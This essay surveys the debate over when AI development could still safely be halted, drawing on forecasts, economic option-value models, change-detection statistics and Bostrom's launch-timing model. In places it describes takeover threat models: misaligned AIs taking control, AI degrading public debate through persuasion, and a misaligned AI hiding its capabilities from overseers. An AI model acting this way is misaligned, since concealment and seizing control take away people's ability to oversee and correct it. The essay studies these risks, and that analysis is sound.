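# Can Anyone Recognise the Last Safe Moment to Halt AI Development?

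## What is a last safe moment, and why wait for it?

The last safe moment to halt AI development is the latest time at which a decision to stop would still take effect before some disaster becomes unavoidable. Many people accept that companies and governments might one day have to stop building more powerful AI, but they would keep going for now, take the benefits, and halt when the evidence of danger is strong enough. This wait-and-see strategy works only if somebody can tell that the last safe moment is coming before it has passed.

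In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked all AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival, replied in TIME that this was better than nothing but far too little. The labs kept training. In late 2026 company heads, forecasters and safety researchers are still arguing about a halt, and much of their disagreement is about timing.

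### The timeline

A threshold is a level of some quantity beyond which a bad outcome is impossible, or far harder, to prevent. The quantity might be the share of AI research that AI systems do, or the share of an economy that would fail without them. The point of no return is when the world crosses the threshold, which may happen long before anyone gets hurt.

Stopping also takes time. Somebody has to confirm that a warning is real, somebody has to decide to halt, and then the halt has to reach every lab and country that matters. Together these make up the response time, which gives a simple subtraction:

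last safe moment = point of no return − response time

The lead time is the gap between a usable warning and the point of no return. Waiting works if the lead time is at least as long as the response time.

Suppose the point of no return falls in January 2030 and a halt takes eighteen months to arrange. The last safe moment is then July 2028. A convincing warning in January 2029 would come six months too late, even though the point of no return would still be a year away. The people who received it would probably feel that they had caught the problem early, since nothing bad would have happened yet.

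Nothing marks the last safe moment when it passes. Its timing also depends on how fast governments can halt AI development. It shifts later if they prepare and can halt faster, and earlier if halting gets slower, even if AI advances exactly as before.

### Why the point of no return can come years early

Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known version of this argument in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He defined the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argued that this day might come years before the milestones forecasters usually watch for, such as a doubling of world output in four years or the release of a superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work). He was thinking partly about careers, because long training is of little use if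 the chance to help has gone by the time it ends.

He gave three examples. In the first, a lab has a superhuman AI locked in a secure computer, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other groups are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. AI might take years to take over, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, many weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that no government can take the risk seriously.

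Only the first of these requires a very capable AI. In the other two, the political ability to halt development runs out, and someone watching only for such an AI would miss it.

A commenter under Kokotajlo's post pointed out a weakness in the argument. The moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong a net is available. A point of no return likewise depends on what people are able to do, so nobody can identify it by looking at the AI systems alone. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had meant it relative to a particular group and the influence that group still has. This seems right, and it means that countries can delay the point of no return by preparing, for example by drafting a treaty in advance.

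### Which thresholds people have in mind

The one that comes up most is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do the research faster, and years of progress happen in months. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) describes the related idea of recursive self-improvement as a threshold beyond which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention. People might still attend the meetings at that stage, but they would follow only simplified accounts of what the AI systems had found.

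Loss of human control is a separate threshold, though an explosion could lead to it. It means AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Kokotajlo connected the two in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that without a substantial slowdown, misaligned AIs would probably be in charge within a couple of years.

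The third is dependence. A country that runs its army, hospitals and tax office on AI may be unable to withdraw it even if the AI never rebels, particularly if a rival keeps its own. Some people think this has already happened. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*, Prakash Narayanan took the position that the point of no return was economic and had passed months earlier.

These would not necessarily arrive together or in a fixed order, and a signal that helps with one may be useless for another.

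### Why wait?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds a clear version of the waiting position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He adds in brackets: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does want to slow down, and his proposals include a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors. He keeps a full halt in reserve until the evidence changes, but does not specify in the bracketed remark what evidence would justify one.

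Others who would wait are much more worried. In *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It’s Too Late* (2024), Otto Barten wanted governments to force labs to pause once AI reached "near-takeover levels". Barten runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that later set out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once they got "too close to loss of control". This is a conditional commitment, a promise made in advance to act if a specified event happens.

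One reason to wait is that delay costs lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might cure. He starts with a blunt calculation. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch raises average life expectancy whenever

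(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any x below about 97%. The number is startling, but a lot of it comes from what Bostrom chose to count. He considers only people who already exist, and leaves for another day the future generations that extinction would prevent. Anyone who cares much about those generations will accept far less risk.

Even on his own assumptions, Bostrom would often pause, but late in development. He argues that safety researchers do not yet have the system that matters most. Once they have it, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year after that, and then diminishing returns. So in many cases he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it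 fully.

Bostrom's harbour, where people study a finished but unreleased AGI in a lab, looks very much like Kokotajlo's first example of being too late. The two cases differ in whether other groups are close behind and whether anyone can hold them back.

Waiting also brings better evidence. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who thinks it is too early to pause, told Patel that the evidence for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is not strong enough to justify high confidence in one. He put the probability at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Erdil is right, a few more years would probably provide the evidence needed to settle the question, and the world would lose little by waiting.

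Another reason to wait is political. Patel subtitled the episode with a line from the conversation, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Bostrom lists ways an early pause could backfire. People may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would help. Work may move to less careful developers or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends.

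Some people who support a halt also worry about rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### Why stop early?

People who want to stop now often compare AI development to a train running through fog towards a cliff. There may be no cliff, but if there is one, the driver cannot see it, and the train needs a long distance to stop.

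Part of their case is that the line may be invisible. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that key thresholds "may not be obvious" and that a lab might cross one without noticing. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so they would set the limit well short of where the danger might begin.

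Their draft treaty shows how far short of the last safe moment they would stop. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already available when they wrote, took about 4 × 10²⁴. They would therefore set the limit below what the leading labs had already reached, and accept the drawbacks of stopping too soon.

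The other part of the case is that a halt becomes harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues argue that it must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. After that, controlling training is no longer enough, because running the finished model is dangerous too, and policing that is far more invasive. Chips also spread to more owners every year, and states may build secret data centres. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so after four years inspectors would have to find clusters some eighty times smaller to keep the same level of control.

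Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

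Eli Lifland (2026) addresses the problem of rivals in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a direct reply to Amodei. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China would not agree, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company, which would resume training if nobody followed. Either plan limits the harm from a failed pause, but neither removes Bostrom's worry that a failure would make it harder to win support for the next one.

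Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people misjudge the relative harms of stopping AI too much and stopping it too little. She considers the first tiny compared with the second, and thinks a society that halted AI would be unlikely to leave it halted for an extremely long time. Bostrom lists a pause that becomes a permanent ban among his fears. If Grace is right that a halt is unlikely to last that long, much of the case against stopping early is about delay, which by Bostrom's count still means lives lost.

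### What if there is no threshold?

Some people reject both camps' assumption that there is a last safe moment. In "Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?", a debate on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* podcast (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued the "normal technology" side against Kokotajlo. If AI is like earlier technologies that societies adapted to as they went along, there is no single date to identify, and people can correct mistakes after they appear.

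People can doubt that there is a clear threshold and still believe in the danger. The commenter with the falling ball expected real influence over events to be so tangled that there would be no usefully identifiable point of no return. On that view, humanity loses its chances gradually, and a pessimist should think that most of the loss has already happened. Kokotajlo himself allowed that control might slip away over several years, or might have begun to already. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, ranging from AI that writes code for filtering data, which labs have used for years, to AI that builds its own successors with no human understanding of the process. Amodei still wants to draw a line somewhere in between, but people would have to choose where it goes.

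If the risk from AI development rises gradually, with no sharp threshold, that is good news for people who expect to notice trouble and correct it. But people waiting for an unmistakable sign may never see one, because each day may look like the day before.

### What waiting has to assume

A plan to continue now and halt later needs four things to be true together:

1. A signal exists. Something measurable changes before the point of no return.
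2. It comes early enough, so that the lead time is at least as long as the response time.
3. Someone sees it, and recognises it for what it is.
4. They act, and the halt takes hold where it needs to.

One failure is enough to make the plan fail, and the cases above fail in different places. In Yudkowsky's case, a lab crosses a threshold that nobody recognised. In Kokotajlo's economy full of profitable narrow AIs, people may see the problem clearly but be unable to get a slowdown through politics. In Christiano's case, labs have watched their own models go wrong, but by then a competitor has the same technology.

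## How early must a warning come, and when does waiting pay?

A warning helps only if it leaves as much time as the response takes. Many measures of AI progress grow by doubling, and for those anyone can work out how early the warning must be. If an indicator doubles every d months and the response time is R months, it will double R/d more times before a halt takes effect. So someone has to raise the alarm while the indicator is still at

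2^(−R/d)

of the threshold. With a response time of 12 months and a doubling every 4 months, three doublings remain, and the alarm has to come at 12.5% of the threshold. If the indicator doubles every 2 months, six doublings remain and the figure is 1.6%.

| Doubling time | 6-month response | 12-month response | 18-month response | 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% | 35% | 21% | 12.5% |
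| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| 2 months | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Suppose the threshold is AI that can finish, alone, a project that would take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours. If the response takes 12 months and the length of project AI can finish doubles every four months, the warning has to come when AI can manage 250-hour projects, about six weeks of work. If the length doubles every two months, the warning has to come at 31 hours, and someone would have to argue for a worldwide halt on the grounds that AI can do four days' work.

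That assumes people know where the threshold is. If the true threshold is a tenth of their guess, they have 3.3 fewer doublings than they expected. At four months per doubling, they lose 13 months, which is more than the whole response time. To be safe against an error that large, they would have to raise the alarm at 1.25% of their best guess.

The doublings may also get shorter, as they would in an intelligence explosion. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 80% as long as the one before. Three doublings then take just under ten months, so an alarm at 12.5% of the threshold comes about two months too late to leave a full year. It would have to come at about 6%, or at about 1% if each doubling takes 70% as long as the last. If the ratio is two-thirds, all the remaining doublings together take no more than 12 months, so once a doubling takes four months,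 no alarm level is low enough. No real quantity doubles forever, but people in this position would need to watch the doubling time as closely as the level.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds this kind of feedback into an economic model of an AI lab. The model starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, which takes 18 months without regulation. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the final AI does research ten times as fast as the first one on the same hardware. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's example, the equations imply that the lab makes only about 30% of its progress in the first 12 months. A regulator who needs a year to stop the lab before the end has to start by the six-month mark, when the lab has made about 10%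 of its progress.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied when to delay an irreversible decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed choices such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. People who leave it alone can still develop it later, but they cannot restore it once they have developed it. If they expect to learn more about what it is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. If a company cannot get back the money it spends on a factory, it should build only when the expected return covers both the cost and the value of the option to wait, which it gives up by building.

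An example with invented numbers shows how much waiting can add. A lab is considering an irreversible step. There is a 60% chance that the step is safe and brings a gain of 10, and a 40% chance that it is dangerous and brings a loss of 12. The step is worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 on average, so the lab would go ahead. Now suppose the lab could halt for a year, at a loss of 1, and would know by the end whether the step was safe. It would take the step only if it was safe, so the plan would be worth 6 − 1 = 5 on average.

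In this literature, "waiting" means delaying the irreversible step. If that step is building more powerful AI, the theory supports halting now and learning more. A wait-and-see strategy that continues building would take the step too soon.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, make this argument about technologies such as AI. In their model a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn about it by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. A firm can scale the technology up but never back down, so going slowly now keeps open the option of halting later. The firm may also care less about the harm than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how far the technology may scale in each period and adjusts the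 cap as new information arrives. In a version with a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only one of the equally protective policies that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

The option-value argument works only if people learn something useful during the halt. If most of what they need to know comes from building the next system, a year of waiting may leave them as unsure as before. In the lab example, suppose the year might not settle the question, in which case the lab goes ahead knowing no more than before. Halting then beats continuing only if the probability of settling the question is above about 21%.

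The argument also holds only if the halt is reversible. The firm in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can always start again after a pause, but real governments might not. Bostrom describes two ways in which a short halt could go on indefinitely. In the first, people think "not today" each time a launch date for superintelligence arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. In the second, everyone acts consistently, but the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. They have decades to spare, so they prefer to wait, and by the time they are old, others with the same preference have replaced them.

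If a halt might become permanent, halting is also partly irreversible, so option value can favour either halting or continuing. The lab in the example should still halt if the chance of the halt becoming permanent is below 63%, provided the year is certain to settle the question. If the year has only a 50% chance of settling it, the limit drops to 39%. These percentages apply only to the example, but they show that the decision depends on how likely a halt is to become permanent and how likely the year is to settle the question. Someone like Grace, who thinks a society that stopped AI would probably restart it fairly soon, will see a lot of option value in halting, while someone who expects a permanent ban and thinks researchers learn mainly by building may see more in continuing.

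### When is a warning strong enough?

Suppose a warning has arrived and somebody has to decide. Let p be the probability that the threshold really is just ahead. A needless halt costs C, and the chance of it being needless is 1 − p. A miss costs L, and the chance of one is p. Halting is the better bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If failing to halt before a disaster is as bad as halting needlessly, people should halt when the danger is more likely than not. If it is 19 times as bad, they should halt at a 5% chance of danger. If it is a thousand times as bad, 0.1% is enough. Anyone who demands proof of danger before halting is treating a needless halt as far worse than a disaster, whether or not they mean to.

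L is only the loss that a halt would prevent. Suppose a disaster is 19 times as bad as a needless halt, but rivals would carry on, so a halt would prevent only a tenth of the loss. The probability of disaster needed to justify a halt then rises from 5% to about 34%. After the last safe moment, a halt prevents nothing, so L is zero and halting isn't worthwhile even if disaster is certain.

The probability that a threshold is close can also remain quite low after a convincing alarm. Suppose that probability is 5% in any given year, and a test raises an alarm in 80% of the years when a threshold is close and in 20% of the years when none is. In 1,000 years, a threshold would be close in 50, and the test would raise an alarm in 40 of those. It would also raise a false alarm in 190 of the other 950 years. So only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, would be real. If the test raises no alarm, the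 probability drops from 5% to about 1.3%.

Whether 17% is enough to justify a halt depends on C and L. Under the halt rule, it is enough for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a needless halt. But someone who thinks a miss is more than 76 times as bad should halt even when the test gives no warning, because 1.3% is enough for them. The test changes the decision only for people whose ratio is between those two numbers. This may explain why new evidence about AI settles so few arguments. Yudkowsky's ratio is presumably far above 76, and the ratio of a person who cares mostly about curing today's patients could easily be below 4.75.

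More tests would help if they failed independently. After two such alarms in the same year, the probability would be about 46%, and after three about 77%. Tests that tend to fail together would add much less, and each extra test takes time to run.

### How long it takes to be sure

Statisticians have worked out how fast anyone can spot a change in a noisy stream of numbers, a problem they call quickest change detection. The numbers arrive one at a time, and at some unknown moment the process producing them changes. The observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many false alarms.

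The standard method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each new figure gets a positive score if it fits "something has changed" better than "nothing has changed", and a negative score if it fits worse. The watcher keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises the alarm when the total passes a set threshold. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) credits Page with proposing the method in 1954. Gary Lorden in 1971 and Moustakides in 1986 proved that it is the best possible. Lorden was the first to judge detectors by their worst-case delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work.

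Lorden also proved that there is a limit to how fast any detector can be. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start making things up, explains the limit in terms of evidence. To keep false alarms rare, the watcher has to collect a certain amount of evidence before acting, and each new observation supplies only so much. Roughly,

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

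The information per observation measures how different the figures look before and after the change.

Suppose an AI indicator produces one figure a month, and governments will tolerate one false alarm every ten years, or 120 months. Suppose also that the figures follow a bell curve, and that the change to be detected raises their average by one standard deviation, the typical size of their scatter. Each month then provides half a unit of information. The delay in detecting the change is the natural logarithm of 120, about 4.8, divided by 0.5, or a little under ten months.

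*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out that faint changes take much longer to detect. If the change in the example is half as large, each month supplies a quarter as much information and the delay grows to more than three years. If it is twice as large, the delay is about ten weeks. Governments would gain more from a less noisy indicator than from tolerating more false alarms. Even if they accepted one false alarm a year instead of one a decade, they would still need five months to detect the original change.

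This delay counts towards the response time. If governments need ten months to be sure and another twelve to stop development, the doubling formula implies that the change has to begin when an indicator that doubles every four months is at about 2% of the threshold. If the indicator doubles every two months, the change has to begin when it is at about 0.05%.

Even these numbers are probably optimistic. The classical theory assumes that the watcher knows what the figures look like before and after the change. Factory engineers who have seen the same machine break down many times may know this, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. With only a few years of data, it is also hard to check that an alarm would go off by mistake only once a decade.

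### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's working paper is the most developed attempt to calculate when waiting is worthwhile. It compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and also works out the best launch date.

In this version people die at a constant rate until launch, about 2.5% a year. A successful launch lowers that rate sharply, and a failed one kills everyone. Safety research lowers the chance of failure by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting therefore makes the launch safer, but fewer of the people alive today live to see it. The launch date that gives them the longest average life is

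t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of failure today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

The same mathematics gives a simpler rule, which is to launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The starting risk affects how long this takes but not the threshold. Most of the waiting times below come from Bostrom's table, and the last column comes from the rule.

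| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | now | now | now | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter who reprogrammed the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

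In the top row, where safety research is slow, the best choice in the model is to launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone, because by the time the odds improved much, most people alive today would be dead anyway. Bostrom points out that the best wait is short both when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because delay achieves little. Long waits make sense only when progress falls between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

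He then assumes that people discount the future by 3% a year, which makes a thousand-year life worth much less to them and moves the best launch date later. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the answer changes from "now" to "never". If life after the launch would be twice as good as life today, the date moves earlier again.

His advice to pause late comes from a version that assigns numbers to the burst of safety progress he expects once AGI exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In many cases the best pause is a few months or a little over a year. His advice to hurry before that pause comes from a version in which the people in charge also choose how soon AGI arrives. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it at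 once if possible and then wait 1.3 years before launching it.

These pause lengths come almost directly from Bostrom's assumptions. His table for this version covers 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk, and some pause is best in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the pause ends exactly when one of his assumed phases of safety research ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The advice changes if safety research does not speed up when AGI arrives, or if the fast phase lasts three years. His reasons for expecting a fast phase are sensible, but nobody has observed one.

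The last version of the model drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They run a new safety test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they do not. This resembles the wait-and-see strategy that some people favour, and in the model it does better than any fixed launch date.

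But passing the tests does little to distinguish a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone from one with a 20% chance, because the first passes nine times in ten and the second eight times in ten. Bostrom acknowledges that such tests are better at picking out clearly terrible systems, and he warns that they are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

### Replies to Bostrom

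Most critics have objected that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and a commenter under his paper tested how much his results depend on that. The commenter took the case with a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, where the best wait is eight months and average life expectancy is 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy, leaving 1,008 years, to make it likelier that future generations exist, they would wait 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the chance of extinction at launch would then fall from about 19% to about 6%. The same trade delayed every launch date in that table by at least four years.

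*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier paper by Binder that Bostrom cites, weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of some other catastrophe. It concludes that humanity could rationally accept a launch risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more. Bostrom's formula shows the same pattern. Suppose the only danger in delay were a 0.1% yearly chance that civilisation ends for some other reason, instead of a 2.5% yearly chance that each person dies. With 10% yearly safety progress, the risk at which to launch would fall from 19% to just under 1%. Disagreement about when to stop waiting is therefore largely about whose lives count.

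In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that even people alive today want what the model maximises. He thinks the average person would not accept anything near a 20% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he told commenters not to focus too much on the exact numbers. Haggstrom calls this kind of disclaimer a way of dodging responsibility, since Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first.

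Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a long life. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that arrives without it and agrees that this could make the best launch date considerably later, but he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He told the commenters that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took that as another reason to pause late.

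Some people who worry about AI risk also prefer a later pause. Tom Davidson wrote, tentatively, that he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He still supports efforts to bring a pause closer, because the world is very far from one and may need it by then.

A late pause requires people to notice when AGI has arrived. Haggstrom quotes Amodei as saying that everyone in Washington would know if a lab had the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but replies that a misaligned AI might hide how capable it is. The pause also has to fit within the leading company's head start, which Bostrom puts at a few months, unless rivals agree to stop too. One company acting alone could therefore probably not complete the 1.3-year pause that Bostrom's model often favours.

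The timing of the danger also matters. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a lab can safely keep an AGI unreleased for as long as it likes. In Gan's model, danger arises throughout development, both from each step to a stronger model and from every month in which a model is running, even during a pause. Gan then imagines a regulator who promises to keep the chance of catastrophe to around 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. If the risk has already exceeded the monthly limit earlier in development, a pause at the end is too late to keep the first promise.

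Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the lab used all its computers for it. Gan's solution is to pause at the start. The lab does only safety research for some months, then follows the original development schedule. Because computing power grows during the pause, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to keep to that schedule, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

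Gan accepts that safety research may work better later, as Bostrom expects, and that this would favour a later pause. The central unknown in both models is how much a month of research improves safety, and nobody has measured it.

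## Why do some systems recover more slowly before they tip?

People who set an alarm at some percentage of a threshold need to know roughly where the threshold is. Ecologists usually can't say in advance how much fertiliser a lake can take before it turns green, or how much fishing a cod stock can withstand, so many of them watch how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances. Some systems recover more and more slowly as they near a tipping point, a threshold at which their own feedbacks carry them into a different state. This is called critical slowing down, and in principle people can measure it without knowing where the tipping point is.

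Physicists described the effect first. Wissel applied it in 1984 to the kind of tipping point that ecologists study (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, 2026). It became well known in 2009, when Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in a *Nature* review that lakes, climates, brains and perhaps financial markets could show the same symptoms before an abrupt change, because the mathematics near a tipping point is much the same in all of them. The review is also the basis of a chapter in Dakos's thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011).

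### A ball in a valley

Picture a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a low hill on one side and a deeper valley beyond it. The ball's position stands for the state of the system, such as how clear a lake is. A small push moves the ball up the slope and it rolls back, quickly if the sides are steep. (It helps to imagine the valley full of honey, so that the ball settles without swinging back and forth.)

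If the valley slowly becomes shallower, the ball stays near the bottom, and someone who looks only at its position will notice little change. But the ball takes longer to roll back after the same push. The hill also gets lower, and once it is gone, the ball rolls into the deeper valley without a push.

In a shallow lake, for example, underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow, so the lake can stay clear while fertiliser builds up in it. Past a certain level of fertiliser, the water clouds over, the plants die, and loose mud and algae keep the water cloudy. Cutting the fertiliser to just below that level does not bring the plants back. People have to cut it much further, which is why they would like a warning before the lake tips.

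### The simplest model

The standard model of such a tipping point has one equation:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast x changes, and m is the driver, an outside condition that worsens as m falls. The system rests when dx/dt is zero, which happens when x is √m or −√m.

When m = 1, the state x = 1 is stable, like the valley floor. If something pushes x up to 1.1, the speed is 1 − 1.21 = −0.21, so x falls back towards 1. If something pushes it down to 0.9, the speed is +0.19, so x rises again. The other resting point, x = −1, is like the hilltop. If x drops even slightly below −1, it keeps falling, faster and faster. As m shrinks, the two resting points move towards each other. They meet when m reaches zero, and below zero there is no resting point. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

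To find how fast the system recovers, suppose a shock leaves a gap g between x and its resting place, so that x = √m + g. The equation then gives a speed of

m − (√m + g)² = −2√m × g − g²

For a small gap, g² is tiny and can be ignored. So x returns at a speed of 2√m times the remaining gap, and the recovery rate is

k = 2√m

After time t, a fraction e^(−kt) of the gap is left, where e is about 2.718. With m = 1, k is 2 and half the gap closes in about 0.35 units of time. With m = 0.01, k is 0.2 and the same recovery takes ten times as long. At the tipping point, k is zero and the system does not recover.

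The distance from the valley floor to the hilltop is also 2√m, so in this model the recovery rate is a direct measure of the safety margin. Dakos derives the same result for a closely related equation, and adds that in more realistic models the recovery rate and the safety margin still shrink together, often nearly in proportion.

### Two signals in ordinary data

Weather, disease and chance disturb natural systems all the time, so researchers can look for slowing recovery without disturbing a system themselves, which is rarely practical for something like an ocean current. If recovery slows, two things change in ordinary measurements.

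One is the correlation between successive observations. Suppose people measure the system at intervals of Δt. By the time of the next measurement, a fraction e^(−kΔt) of any gap is still there. The rest of what they see comes from new shocks, which have nothing to do with the earlier measurement. So the correlation between one observation and the next is

e^(−kΔt)

and it rises towards 1 as k falls.

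The other is the variance, the average squared distance from the resting state. Let s be the strength of the shocks, defined so that they add s² to the variance in each unit of time. Recovery removes variance. If every gap shrinks by 1%, its square shrinks by about 2%, so recovery at rate k removes variance at a rate of 2k times whatever variance there is. The two balance when the variance is

s² / (2k)

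With yearly data, a fall in k from 1 to 0.1 raises the correlation from 0.37 to 0.90 and multiplies the variance by ten.

That looks like a very clear warning, but most of it comes late. Suppose the driver m falls at a steady pace from 0.25 to zero over a hundred years. The formulas then give these values:

| Years until the tipping point | Recovery rate k | Time to recover halfway | Correlation between successive years | Variance compared with the start |
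|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 8 months | 0.37 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 12 months | 0.49 | 1.4 times |
| 25 | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.61 | 2 times |
| 10 | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.73 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 0.10 | 7 years | 0.90 | 10 times |

Halfway to the tipping point, the correlation has risen by only 0.12. A correlation estimated from 30 yearly values is typically off by about 0.16, so nobody could be confident that anything had changed. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say a usable estimate needs at least 30 to 50 observations. With yearly data, each estimate covers at least three decades, and the older years partly hide the recent slowing.

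The last row is also too optimistic. A system that needs seven years to recover halfway cannot keep up with a driver that will reach the tipping point in one year. It may well have tipped already. If the shocks have a strength of 0.05, the typical fluctuation in that row is about 0.11, which is more than the 0.10 distance to the hilltop. Scheffer and colleagues accept that shocks will often trigger the change well before the tipping point, and that its date remains hard to predict even when the signals are rising.

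### What the theory assumes

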